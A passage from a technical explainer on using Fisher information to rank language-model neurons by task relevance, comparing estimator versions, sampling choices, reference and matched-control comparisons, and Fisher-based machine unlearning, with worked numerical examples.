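    repeat R times:
        y = continuation sampled from the model, given x
        run the model on x followed by y, multiplying the
            activations in layer l by gate[l] at every position
        logp = sum of log-probabilities of the tokens in y
        grad = gradient of logp with respect to all gates
        for each layer l:
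            total[l] += grad[l] ** 2      # square, then add

score[l] = total[l] / (N * R)             # for every layer l
rank neurons by score, highest first
```

`logp` includes only the continuation's tokens, but the gates also act on the prompt, because a neuron's activity there can influence the continuation. Wu and colleagues don't divide the log-probability by the continuation's length.

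The easiest mistake is to process several examples at once and square the sum of their gradients, which lets positive and negative gradients cancel. Giving each example its own copy of the gates avoids this, because one backward pass then returns a separate gradient to square for each example.

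## Which version of Fisher information should be estimated, and at what cost?

The procedure above samples continuations from the model. Papers that take them from the dataset often call the result "the Fisher" as well. Implementations also differ in whether they square the gradients before or after summing them, and this seemingly small difference matters.

### Four versions of the estimate

Let $g(x, y)$ be the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ with respect to one neuron's gate, for context $x$ and output $y$. Given contexts $x_1 \dots x_N$ with dataset labels $y_1 \dots y_N$, researchers compute one of the four averages below. The last column gives the expected result for a neuron that adds 1 to the logit, when the model gives token A a probability of 0.99 but 10 per cent of the labels are token B.

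| Version | Formula | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sum_y p(y \mid x_n)\, g(x_n, y)^2$ | 0.0099 |
| Sampled | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n g(x_n, \tilde y_n)^2$, with $\tilde y_n$ sampled from the model | 0.0099 |
| Empirical | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_n g(x_n, y_n)^2$ | 0.098 |
| Minibatch | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{b} \big(\sum_{n \in b} g(x_n, y_n)\big)^2$, over batches $b$ of 128 | 1.13 |

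The gate gradient is again 0.01 for token A and $-0.99$ for token B. The exact version weights B's large squared gradient by 0.01, the model's probability for B. The empirical version weights it by 0.1, the frequency of B among the labels, so its result is about ten times higher. The two would agree if 1 per cent of the labels were B.

In the minibatch version, gradients of $+1$ and $-1$ from two examples cancel to 0, although the average of their squares is 1. Van de Ven suspects this version spread because PyTorch, the standard programming library, returns gradients already summed over a batch. He found it in two popular libraries for continual learning (training one network on a series of tasks) and thinks it is probably the most common version in that field.

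Squaring the sum does give an unbiased estimate if the outputs are sampled from the model, as Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fishers for Free?*. The square of a sum contains the squares we want plus products of gradients from different examples. With sampled outputs every gradient has a mean of zero, so the products average out, but with dataset labels they don't. In the table's example the labels give a mean gradient of $-0.09$, and the expected result for a batch of size $B$ is $0.09 + 0.0081B$. At $B = 128$ the second term, which is an artefact of batching, is more than ten times the first.

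Even with sampled outputs, squaring gradients only after summing them over each batch wastes data. A thousand examples in batches of 128 give only eight squared values to average. If the batch sums are normally distributed, the standard error of that average is half its value.

### When the empirical Fisher fails

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, object to the name itself. An empirical estimate of something normally approaches it as the data grow. The empirical Fisher uses labels that the model didn't generate, so more data bring it closer to its own limit, which may lie somewhere else. (Statisticians often use "empirical Fisher" for the version with real inputs and the model's outputs, which machine learning papers call simply the Fisher. A paper's formula is a safer guide than its wording.)

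According to Kunstner and colleagues, the empirical Fisher matches the true one only if the model can reproduce the true distribution of labels and there is enough data, relative to the model's size, to find the right parameters. The usual defence of the empirical Fisher, that it matches the true one once the model fits the data well, therefore requires more than good accuracy. In their logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher approximated the true one well for a model with 73 per cent accuracy whose assumptions held, but poorly for models with at least 85 per cent accuracy whose assumptions didn't.

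*On the interplay between noise and curvature* (2019) makes the same point with a simpler problem, estimating the mean of some numbers. The loss it uses is equivalent to assuming that the numbers have a variance of 1, so the Fisher information for the mean is 1 per observation. The empirical version converges to the actual variance of the numbers. If that variance is 9, the estimate converges to a value nine times too high, and collecting more numbers does not correct this.

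A model that fits its data too well causes the opposite error. If it has memorized its examples and gives each label a probability of 0.999, the empirical Fisher in the two-token case is 0.000001, while the Fisher information is about 0.001. Kunstner and colleagues warn that large networks come close to this on their training data.

Their paper is about optimization, where an algorithm divides by the matrix, so errors in its scale lead to bad steps. On a regression dataset of Boston house prices, the empirical Fisher update sometimes pointed almost opposite to the true Fisher update, but on another dataset, a1a, the approximation worked well. A ranking is less sensitive to error, since multiplying every neuron's score by the same factor doesn't change the order.

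However, the errors can differ between neurons, which can change their ranking. Suppose a second neuron also adds 1 to the logit, like the neuron in the table, but in contexts where the model gives A a probability of 0.95 and 95 per cent of the labels are A. Both versions give this second neuron a score of 0.0475. It ranks above the first neuron by Fisher information, where the first scores 0.0099, but below it by the empirical Fisher, where the first scores 0.098. The empirical version gives extra weight to examples whose labels had a low probability under the model, so it gives higher scores to neurons that are influential where the model is wrong.

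### The case for using it anyway

Singh and Alistarh (2020) answered Kunstner and colleagues directly in their paper on *WoodFisher*, a method for pruning image networks. In their experiments, the gradients of individual examples did not vanish in well-trained networks, and a few hundred examples were enough. They also plotted the empirical Fisher of a small image classifier, computed on 100 examples, next to the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. The two matrices had much the same pattern and differed mainly in scale, even after a single pass through the training data. This similarity is encouraging for rankings, but the comparison was largely by eye and used the second derivatives of the loss rather than the true Fisher.

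*Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (2021) comes closer to ranking, since its method trains only the highest-scoring weights. It reports similar performance from the true and the empirical Fisher. Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, cite the criticism of the empirical Fisher but still call it practical. So the empirical Fisher often works, but the evidence comes from whole methods that may work with any sensible ranking, and none of it concerns neurons in a language model.

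How well a language model fits the labels probably varies a great deal. A base model learns to match the frequencies of ordinary text, so the two versions should be fairly close on such text. I expect larger gaps on tasks the model does badly, on benchmark answers it has memorized, and in chat models scored on answers written by people, whose style differs from the style these models were trained to produce.

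Kunstner and colleagues note that sampling one output from the model for each input gives an unbiased estimate of the Fisher information with the same amount of computation as the empirical version. The usual argument for the empirical version, that it takes less computation, is therefore weak. Researchers who want to measure how strongly a neuron affects the log-probability of the given answer should use the empirical Fisher, but they should not expect half the score to predict the KL divergence.

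### A direct comparison, in continual learning

van de Ven ran the versions against each other inside elastic weight consolidation, the method that uses Fisher information to hold important weights near their old values. He used two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, each split into five tasks of two classes, and repeated every experiment 30 times. On Split MNIST the version made almost no difference: all of them ended between 98.9 and 99.1 per cent accuracy, against 85.4 without the penalty. The minibatch version needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. The results on Split CIFAR-10 were more spread out. In the table, extra time is the total training time minus that of the run without a penalty.

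| Version | Final accuracy (%), with standard error | Extra time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all images | 84.91 ± 0.65 | 345 |
| Exact, 500 images | 84.57 ± 0.72 | 41 |
| Sampled | 83.77 ± 0.72 | 190 |
| Empirical | 83.28 ± 0.77 | 190 |
| Minibatch of 128 | 83.38 ± 0.66 | 40 |
| No penalty | 69.53 ± 1.34 | 0 |

van de Ven concludes that it is better to compute the Fisher exactly on fewer examples than to approximate it on all of them. The timings support him, but the accuracies are less decisive than he suggests. The gap between the exact and the empirical version is 1.6 points, and if the runs are independent its standard error is about 1. Any version recovered most of what the penalty had to offer.

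The experiment tested continual learning in small image networks. The penalty strength was tuned separately for each version, which hides errors in scale. The experiment didn't compare rankings of neurons or of anything else. The advice to compute the Fisher information exactly is also hard to follow in a language model, where each output is one of tens of thousands of tokens instead of one of two classes.

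### Tokens and sequences

A continuation of $T$ tokens has the log-probability $\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Its gate gradient is therefore a sum of one gradient per token, $g_1 + \dots + g_T$. A sequence-level score squares the sum, and a token-level score adds the squares. They are related by

$$\Big(\sum_t g_t\Big)^2 = \sum_t g_t^2 + 2\sum_{s<t} g_s\, g_t .$$

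If the model sampled the continuation, $g_t$ has a mean of zero given all the tokens before it, so the products average to zero and the two scores have the same expected value. The Fisher information of a sequence is the sum of the Fisher information of its tokens, each in its own context. The sequence-level estimate needs only one backward pass per continuation, which makes it feasible for Wu and colleagues. It is usually noisier, because the products vanish only on average.

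When the text comes from a dataset, the products of different tokens' gradients do not average to zero. Suppose that each of 100 tokens independently has the label frequencies in the first table. The sum of the squared token gradients is then about 9.8 and the square of their sum is about 90, while the Fisher information is 0.99. Squaring the gradient of a whole reference answer repeats the minibatch mistake, with tokens in place of examples.

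The scores also depend on how sequence length is handled. Suppose one example has 10 tokens, another has 100, and each token carries 0.01 of Fisher information. Their sequence scores are 0.1 and 1.0, so the long example contributes 91 per cent of the total. Many training scripts average the log-probability over tokens, which divides the squared gradient by $T^2$ for a sequence of $T$ tokens. The scores then become 0.001 and 0.0001, and the short example contributes 91 per cent. Dividing the squared gradient by $T$ instead gives 0.01 for both. The undivided squared gradient is right if relevance means the effect on a whole answer, and dividing it by $T$ is right if relevance means the effect on a typical token.

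The score also depends on which tokens are included in the sum. If each of a prompt's 50 tokens contributes 0.05 and a one-token answer contributes 0.25, the total is 2.75, and the answer accounts for 9 per cent of it. A ranking based on that total would mostly reflect how the model predicts questions, so a score for task relevance should include only the answer's tokens.

### Sampling the outputs

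The model's distribution here means the full one, at temperature 1 and with no unlikely tokens cut off. Greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest token, never produces token B in the example with $p = 0.99$, so it gives a Fisher information estimate of 0.0001 instead of 0.0099.

When the model samples a continuation, each token becomes part of the context for the next. If it gets the first step of an arithmetic problem wrong, the rest of the score measures how it continues from a mistake. One can avoid this by keeping the reference answer as context and sampling a token at each position only for its gradient, without adding it to the text. A single forward pass gives the distributions at all positions. Because the sampled tokens are independent and their gradients have zero mean, one backward pass on the sum of their log-probabilities gives an unbiased estimate. This takes no longer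 than the empirical Fisher and needs no text generation. The resulting score measures sensitivity along correct answers rather than along the model's own answers, as free sampling does.

### Passes and memory

The exact version is infeasible to compute for most language tasks. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so 1,000 prompts would need about 50 million backward passes for the first token alone, and there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token continuations. Multiple-choice questions are an exception. With four answer letters, four backward passes per prompt give the exact result if the four probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The score then reflects only the choice between those letters.

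Every other version needs about one forward and one backward pass per example. The backward pass takes less compute than in training because the weights are frozen and only the gates need gradients. Sampling full continuations adds the time needed to generate them token by token. Four continuations for each of 1,000 prompts require 4,000 forward and 4,000 backward passes.

The gate scores need very little storage. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 458,752 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers). Storing one score per neuron takes 1.8 megabytes, while storing one per weight would take 32 gigabytes. Most of the additional memory is used to hold activations for the backward pass, and it grows with the length of the text and the number of examples processed together.

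Li and colleagues looked for an estimate that needs no extra computation. Adam, the usual training algorithm, already keeps a running average of each weight's squared minibatch gradient, and they used it in place of the empirical Fisher in six experiments covering five applications. It did about as well in all of them. It was slightly worse for pruning an image network, nearly identical for choosing which weights of BERT to keep fine-tuned, and better in one of the two experiments on merging models. Computing the Fisher took from 2.5 seconds to about 14 hours, while loading the saved averages took less than a second.

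Reusing Adam's running averages of squared gradients is of little use for ranking neurons by task. The averages reflect whatever data the model last trained on, so they can't separate translation from arithmetic unless someone fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. At Adam's default setting, they cover roughly the last thousand training steps. (Li and colleagues say 10,000, but after 1,000 steps a gradient's weight in the average has already fallen to $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$ of its initial value.) Developers seldom publish the averages with a model. They exist only for trained weights, so they can yield a weight-sum score but not a gate score.

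### How many examples a stable ranking needs

Published sample sizes are mostly in the hundreds. Singh and Alistarh typically used 100 to 400 examples, and van de Ven's result with 500 images was close to the result with the full set. In *Affect and Effect* (2026), which classifies emotions from recordings of brain activity, the empirical Fisher took about 500 samples to come close to the true one. These figures come from other kinds of networks and from matrices of weights, so they are only a starting point for scoring neurons in large language models.

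The number of samples needed depends on how uneven the squared gradients are. For $N$ independent examples, the relative standard error of a score is $\sqrt{(\kappa - 1)/N}$, where $\kappa$ is the mean of $g^4$ divided by the square of the mean of $g^2$. If the gradients follow a bell curve, $\kappa = 3$ and 200 examples give an error of 10 per cent. In the two-token case at $p = 0.99$, $\kappa$ is about 98, and the same precision takes 9,700 samples. With only 100 samples, token B has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing, in which case the estimate is 0.0001. *On the Variance of the Fisher Information for Deep Learning* (2021) studies the error that comes from sampling outputs for a fixed input, and used 1,000 samples to measure its size. Averaging over many contexts helps, because uncertain contexts have higher Fisher information and less noise. For a fixed number of passes, more prompts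 with one continuation each are therefore better than fewer prompts with several, if enough prompts are available.

A practical way to check the scores is to divide the prompts at random into two halves, score every neuron on each half, and compare the rankings within each layer, since differences between layers alone can produce a high correlation. All continuations of a prompt, and all prompts made from the same template, should go in the same half. The check should be repeated with 100, 200 and 400 prompts per half until the agreement stops improving.

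The best way to compare the rankings from the two halves of the data is to count the top neurons they share. If the logarithms of the scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.96 between the halves, the two lists of the top 1 per cent share only about 70 per cent of their neurons, compared with 1 per cent by chance. Many neurons lie close to the cut-off, so small errors move them across it.

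Splitting the data reveals noise but not bias. Given enough data, the minibatch version in the first table would settle near 1.13 in both halves and look reliable despite being biased. Finding out whether the choice of version matters for a given task requires scoring the same prompts with sampled outputs and with dataset labels, then measuring how much the two lists differ.

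## When does a high score mean that a neuron is relevant to a particular task?

A high gate score on translation prompts, even if measured without error, shows only that a neuron matters when the model translates. The neuron may matter just as much for other tasks, such as writing code. Suppose neuron A scores 0.50 on translation prompts and neuron B scores 0.04. The KL approximation then predicts a divergence of 0.25 from removing A and 0.02 from removing B, so A is more important for translation. But if A also scores 0.45 on ordinary text, and B only 0.02, calling A a translation neuron would be a mistake. This can't be detected from the translation scores, because they are averages over translation prompts alone.

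The mistake is harmless for some purposes, such as pruning a model that must still translate, since the model needs both neurons. But switching off translation without affecting anything else requires finding neurons that are specific to translation. This means scoring the same neurons again on reference data, which consists of general examples, and comparing the two sets of scores.

### Units that every task depends on

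Two 2026 conference papers show how heavily a model can depend on a few units, whatever the task. Neither paper ranks the units by Fisher information.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (ICLR 2026), Qin, Yu and colleagues added random noise to a model's embedded input and ranked every unit by how much its activation changed on average. They then set the top units to zero, one after another, until the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a model that guesses evenly among 1,000 tokens has a perplexity of 1,000. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, zeroing between 3 and 45 units was enough to cause the tenfold rise. The table shows four of the models, tested on Wikipedia text.

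| Model | Units set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 million |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a perplexity of 3.86 million is far worse than guessing at random. (Gemma-7B had the rise of 20 orders of magnitude that the abstract attributes to the 72-billion-parameter model.) Three models of about 70 billion parameters also dropped to zero on all seven benchmarks that Qin and colleagues tried, from graduate-level science to code. The method picked out the same units from English, French, German, Chinese and Spanish text, which is consistent with the units not being specific to any language or task.

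Most of these units are coordinates of $h$, the block's output from $W_{\text{out}}$. Every neuron in the layer contributes to each coordinate, so these units are not neurons in the sense used here. Qin and colleagues also zeroed units in the two incoming projections of the feed-forward block. Zeroing a unit in either projection removes a neuron, because the neuron's activation is the product of the two. This did much less damage than zeroing the output units. Removing the top ten raised perplexity from 17.9 to 73.6 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and from 13.5 to 16.5 in the 3-billion-parameter version. Removing the top thousand raised it to 307 and 498, respectively.

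The other paper, *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026), starts from activations. Ji, Chen and colleagues gave each model four prompts, one each for general knowledge, mathematics, code and multilingual work. Within each weight matrix of each layer, they found the units with the largest average activation on each prompt, and kept only those found for all four. They call these units "keystone neurons", although they count rows or columns of attention matrices as neurons too. Across 19 models, the sets ranged from 22 to 11,483 units. Five separate groups of prompts gave much the same set, with an average overlap of 74 to 97 per cent depending on the model.

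In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 keystone units reduced accuracy to zero on four benchmarks where the model had scored between 50 and 79 per cent, and raised perplexity on web text from 11.8 to 522. Zeroing 90 random units changed accuracy by at most about 2 points. Replacing the keystone activations with their average also caused complete failure, so the units weren't just supplying a constant.

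The scores of zero overstate the damage in at least one model. One benchmark, MMLU, is a multiple-choice test with four options, so random answers would score about 25 per cent. A score of zero therefore suggests that the model stopped giving readable answers, which is different from losing its knowledge. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing 126 units also produced four scores of zero, but perplexity on web text rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 after zeroing random units, so the model could still predict text quite well.

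Training only the keystone units can still work well for a particular skill. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics examples. Accuracy on a test of competition problems rose from 49.6 to 51.2 per cent when they updated only the keystone units' weights, but fell to 31.4 per cent when they updated every weight. Training the keystone units on safety judgements worked too. Good results from fine-tuning a set of neurons therefore don't show that the neurons are specific to the task.

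A Fisher ranking might not put such units at the top. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qin and colleagues found four critical units. Zeroing any one of them raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and zeroing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but zeroing all four raised it to 1.59 million. A gate score predicts the effect of removing one neuron alone, so it could easily miss a group like this. Qin and colleagues also ranked units by the size of the perplexity gradient, the closest measure they tried to a Fisher score. Masking up to 1,000 of the top units in each model of roughly 70 billion parameters did only modest damage.

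Other results point the opposite way. When Ji and colleagues multiplied all the keystone outputs in two Qwen models by a common factor, benchmark scores fell steeply once the factor moved modestly away from 1, but they held up over a much wider range when random units were scaled instead. This suggests that a single gate shared by all the keystone units would have high Fisher information, even if their separate gates might not. *Breach in the Shield* (2026) uses a sensitivity measure from information geometry and reports that a small subset of individual parameters, rather than neurons, contributes disproportionately to the brittleness of models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. There is therefore good evidence that models contain units that everything else depends on, but much less evidence about how those units would rank by Fisher information.

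### Comparing task scores with reference scores

Let $T_j$ be neuron $j$'s gate score on the task data and $R_j$ its score on the reference data. The simplest corrections are the difference, $T_j - R_j$, and the ratio, $T_j / R_j$. The table gives both for the two neurons from the start of the section and for a third, C, which has little effect on any output.

| Neuron | Task score | Reference score | Difference | Ratio |
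|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 |
| C | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.00019 | 20 |

We want to find neuron B, but neither rule ranks it first. Subtraction ranks A first, because a 10 per cent change in a large score is larger than a doubling of a small one. Division ranks C first by a wide margin, even though the predicted divergence from removing C is only 0.0001 on the task. When hundreds of thousands of neurons are ranked by ratio, neurons like C can easily fill the top places.

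Adding a small constant $c$ to the reference score before dividing fixes the ranking in this example. With $c = 0.01$, the ratios become 1.09 for A, 1.33 for B and 0.02 for C. B comes first for any $c$ between about 0.0001 and 0.017, so $c$ doesn't need to be precise here, but a very large constant would rank the neurons by task score again. Wu and colleagues add the median score for a similar reason in CANS, which balances a neuron's effect on the target against general disruption. One can also set a minimum task score and use the ratio to rank only the neurons that reach it.

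Pochinkov and Schoots use a ratio-style comparison in *Dissecting Large Language Models*, removing neurons according to their importance for a target capability relative to their importance for the model's overall performance. They conclude that both feed-forward and attention neurons are specialized, meaning that some neurons matter more for certain tasks than others.

Both rules assume that scores on the two datasets are on the same scale, but they often aren't, because scores fall as the model becomes more certain. If the model gives one of two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 on the task and 0.99 on the reference data, every neuron that adds the same amount to a logit in both has a ratio of about 25, so a ratio of 20 would be below average. Dividing each dataset's scores by their median over all neurons removes this shift. Neurons keep the same ranking by ratio, but the difference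 between each neuron's two scores changes, and different neurons may pass a ratio threshold such as 10.

Another approach is to take the top 1 per cent of neurons on the task and remove those that are also in the top 1 per cent on the reference data. This removes A, and C is never on the task list. But with a cut-off at rank 1,000, a neuron ranked 900th on the task and 1,100th on the reference data counts as specific despite the small difference in rank. If two halves of the same dataset share only 70 per cent of their top neurons, the rule would count the other 30 per cent as specific to one half. Removing the top 5 per cent on the reference data instead makes the rule stricter, but also removes some neurons that do lean towards the task. Running the rule on two halves of the reference data shows how many neurons it counts as specific by mistake.

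Normalising within layers corrects a different problem, which is that average scores vary between layers. If scores average 0.01 in layer 30 and 0.001 in layer 5, a neuron scoring 0.02 in layer 30 is at twice its layer's average, and one scoring 0.008 in layer 5 is at eight times. Dividing by the layer average stops one layer from filling the whole list, but A would still rank high within its layer. And if every neuron in layer 30 really matters three times as much for translation as for ordinary text, normalising each dataset by layer reduces the ratio between each neuron's two scores from 3 to 1, which hides the difference.

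Noise affects all of these rules, especially ratios. If each score has a standard error of 20 per cent, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of about 0.28. Llama-3-8B has 458,752 neurons, and the largest of that many normally distributed errors is typically 4.7 standard errors. The top ratio would therefore be nearly 4 even if every neuron's true ratio were 1. To correct for this, researchers can choose the neurons using one half of the prompts and measure their ratios again on the other half.

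### Selective synaptic dampening

The ratio rule has its clearest formulation in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of certain training examples without retraining the model. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, describe and extend their earlier method, selective synaptic dampening. It works on single weights. Let $F_i^{\text{forget}}$ be the diagonal Fisher entry of weight $w_i$ on the data to forget, and $F_i^{\text{all}}$ its entry on the whole training set. The method changes the weight only if the first is more than $\alpha$ times the second:

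$$w_i \leftarrow \beta_i w_i \quad \text{if } F_i^{\text{forget}} > \alpha F_i^{\text{all}}, \qquad \beta_i = \min\!\left(\frac{\lambda F_i^{\text{all}}}{F_i^{\text{forget}}},\, 1\right).$$

Common settings are $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$. A weight of 0.3 with Fisher entries of 0.02 and 0.001 has a ratio of 20, so the method multiplies it by 0.05, which leaves 0.015. Because the threshold is abrupt, the method leaves a weight with a ratio of 9.9 unchanged but reduces one with a ratio of 10.1 by about 90 per cent.

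Using the whole training set for comparison means the method needs to score that set only once, but it also limits the ratio $F_i^{\text{forget}} / F_i^{\text{all}}$. If the data to forget make up a fraction $q$ of the training set, then $F_i^{\text{all}}$ is at least $q F_i^{\text{forget}}$, so the ratio can't exceed $1/q$. The limit is 100 if the data to forget are one of 100 classes of equal size. It is 10 if they are a tenth of the training set, so no weight could pass the usual threshold.

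The weakness of ratios matters less in unlearning than in ranking. Dampening a weight like C wastes effort but should do little harm, because its negligible Fisher information means it has little influence on the output. Citing the same weight as evidence of where the model stores a skill would be seriously misleading.

All the experiments in Foster and colleagues' paper use image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, dampening a ResNet18 to forget lamps reduced its accuracy on lamps from 70.5 per cent to zero, and its accuracy on the other classes only from 76.4 to 76.1. Using the same settings to forget babies reduced accuracy on the other classes to 44.1 per cent, compared with 73.1 for a network retrained without the babies. In a Vision Transformer, dampening reduced accuracy on lamps only from 97.2 to 36.9 per cent.

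The label-free variant, which is the paper's main contribution, replaces the Fisher entries with the average absolute gradient of the squared length of the network's output $f$:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial \lVert f(x_k)\rVert^2}{\partial w_i} \right| .$$

The rest of the rule stays the same. $\Omega_i$ is not Fisher information, because if the outputs are logits, a weight that raises every logit equally can have a high $\Omega_i$ without changing any probability. Fisher information doesn't need labels either if the outputs are sampled from the model.

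Its results were similar to those of the original, though they depended somewhat on the threshold. When the task was to forget rockets, thresholds of 5, 10 and 25 all reduced accuracy on rockets to zero and kept accuracy on the other classes at 74.7 per cent or higher. At a threshold of 1, accuracy on the other classes fell to 16.9 per cent, and at 50 the network still recognised 71.9 per cent of the rockets.

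### How much the result depends on the training run

Foster and colleagues started each unlearning run from the same trained network. In *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 with 75 random seeds, which set the initial weights and data order, and applied each method to all 75 networks. They also found the minibatch mistake in the published code, which squares gradients only after averaging them over a batch, and ran a corrected version alongside it. The table gives the spread in accuracy between networks, in percentage points, when the method removes a whole class. The figures are square roots of the average variances that Lanyon and colleagues report.

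| Method | Spread on the forgotten class | Spread on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Dampening, published code | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| Dampening, corrected code | 21.3 | 9.6 |
| Label-free, published code | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Label-free, corrected code | 0.0 | 0.2 |

For the Fisher-based method, a result from one network is therefore a poor guide to the result from another, even with the same architecture and data. By their calculation, estimating the corrected version's average accuracy on the forgotten class with a 95 per cent interval 2 points wide would require about 1,750 trained networks. The label-free variant gave much more consistent results, though less so when it had to forget a subclass, where the spread with the corrected code was 6.6 points.

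Surprisingly, correcting the code made forgetting less reliable, probably because the old code averaged gradients over batches before squaring them. Suppose that a weight's gradient is 1 on every image to forget, and $+1$ or $-1$ equally often in the full training set. The average squared gradient is 1 in both cases, so the true ratio is 1. Averaging over batches of 64 before squaring gives 1 for the images to forget and about 1/64 for the full set, which raises the ratio to 64. The correction removes this inflation, so fewer weights pass a threshold that suited the inflated ratios. Lanyon and colleagues kept the old threshold and left retuning for later work.

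These figures come from single weights in small image classifiers. The paper also reports sensitivity to the training seed in language models, but it doesn't test whether neuron rankings vary with the seed. Someone who studies one language model can describe the ranking as a fact about that model, and can fine-tune a few copies with different seeds before making a broader claim.

### What else can pass for the task

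Whether a neuron counts as specific to a task depends on the reference data. A neuron that raises the probability of French words will score higher on English-to-French translation than on English prose, and it will pass every rule above, but it would score about the same on translation as on French novels. A neuron with several functions may also look specific because the reference data don't involve its other functions.

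Prompt format causes the same problem. If every arithmetic problem ends in "Answer:" and offers four lettered options, the top neurons may be ones that help the model produce a letter after a colon. Those neurons would be equally important in a geography quiz with the same format.

Differences in answer length can make a neuron seem more or less relevant to a task than it is. For example, a neuron whose only role is to end the answer might have Fisher information of 0.1 at the last token and none elsewhere. Its score per token would be 0.05 on a task with two-token answers and 0.001 on reference texts of 100 tokens, a ratio of 50. Scoring whole answers instead gives 0.1 for both, a ratio of 1. But a neuron that contributes 0.001 at every token would then score 0.002 on the task and 0.1 on the reference texts, and would seem less relevant to the task. No way of dividing by length is right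 for both neurons, so the task answers and reference texts should have similar lengths.

### Matched control prompts

A better comparison uses controls that share everything with the task except the skill. For addition, a control can contain the same digits and have the same answer but require only copying. It also helps to test the same skill in another form. The table shows made-up scores for three neurons on both kinds of test.

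| Prompt | Answer | Addition neuron | Digit neuron | General neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "17 + 25 =" | 42 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| "17, 25, 42. The last number was" | 42 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| "Seventeen plus twenty-five equals" | forty-two | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| "Seventeen, twenty-five, forty-two. The last number was" | forty-two | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

If ordinary prose were the reference, the addition neuron and the digit neuron might both score 0.01 on it, which would not distinguish them. Copying prompts distinguish them because only the addition neuron scores higher on addition than on copying both when the numbers are written as digits and when they are written as words. Comparing prompts with the same answer also prevents differences in answer length from affecting the scores. Confidence can still differ, because the model will probably assign a higher probability to a number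 it copies from the prompt than to one it has to calculate. Dividing each score by the median for that kind of prompt reduces this problem, and using harder copying prompts reduces it more.

Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, built the same kind of control into a test of unlearning. Their training set pairs every colour with every shape exactly once, and the task is to forget one pair. To check whether a detector responds specifically to the loss of the red triangle, they compare the model without the red triangle to one that never saw the red circle, since both models saw red equally often. Of the 20 baselines they tried on this simple synthetic task, only retraining from scratch succeeded for every pair.

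Luo and colleagues also explain why controls need to overlap with the target. When the request is to delete two examples, a detector that responds to only one of them will pass every comparison with deletions that involve neither. Comparing arithmetic with Wikipedia has the same flaw, because a neuron that responds only to digits will pass.

Matched prompts can also enter the score itself. The ordinary gate turns a neuron's activation down to zero. One can instead define a gate that moves it from its value $a$ on the task prompt to its value $a'$ on the control, so that the activation is $a' + m(a - a')$, with $m = 1$ in the unchanged model. The gradient of this gate is

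$$\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial m} = (a - a')\,\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial a},$$

and with outputs drawn from the model, its mean square is again a Fisher information. A neuron with activation 2 on both prompts scores zero, however strongly the output depends on it. If the gradient is 0.3, the ordinary gate would give that neuron $0.6^2 = 0.36$. With the same gradient, a neuron whose activation is 1.0 on the task and 0.2 on the control scores $0.24^2 \approx 0.058$.

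The evidence that this helps is informal. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *do we need sparsity afterall*, one participant ranked neurons by the same product, unsquared, using pairs of prompts that differed in a detail such as the city (Dallas or San Francisco). Many neurons with large gradients had nearly the same activation on both prompts, and many with large differences in activation had tiny gradients. Neither group carried the change from one city to the other. The method needs prompts that line up token by token, which is easy to arrange when one city replaces another but much harder when a control replaces addition with copying.

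## What does a Fisher score leave out?

A neuron can have a low gate score and still be essential to a prediction, even when the prompts are well matched and the estimate has no sampling error. The score estimates the effect of moving one gate slightly while every other gate stays at 1. Researchers usually want to know what a neuron does, or what happens when they remove it completely or remove hundreds of neurons at once.

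### Small changes and complete removal

In the two-token model, suppose one neuron adds 6 to $z$, bringing it to 6. Then $p = 0.9975$, the gate score is $36 \times p(1-p) = 0.089$, and the predicted divergence is 0.044. Removing the neuron lowers $p$ to 0.5, and the true divergence is 0.676, about 15 times the prediction. The neuron from the earlier example, which adds 1 to bring $z$ to 0, has a gate score of 0.25, but removing it gives a divergence of only 0.120. Ranking by gate score therefore puts these two neurons in the wrong order.

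The prediction is too low because the model starts out almost certain, and most of the fall in $p$ comes after $z$ drops below 3. Measuring the same neuron's gate score at lower gate values shows this.

| Gate value $m$ | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
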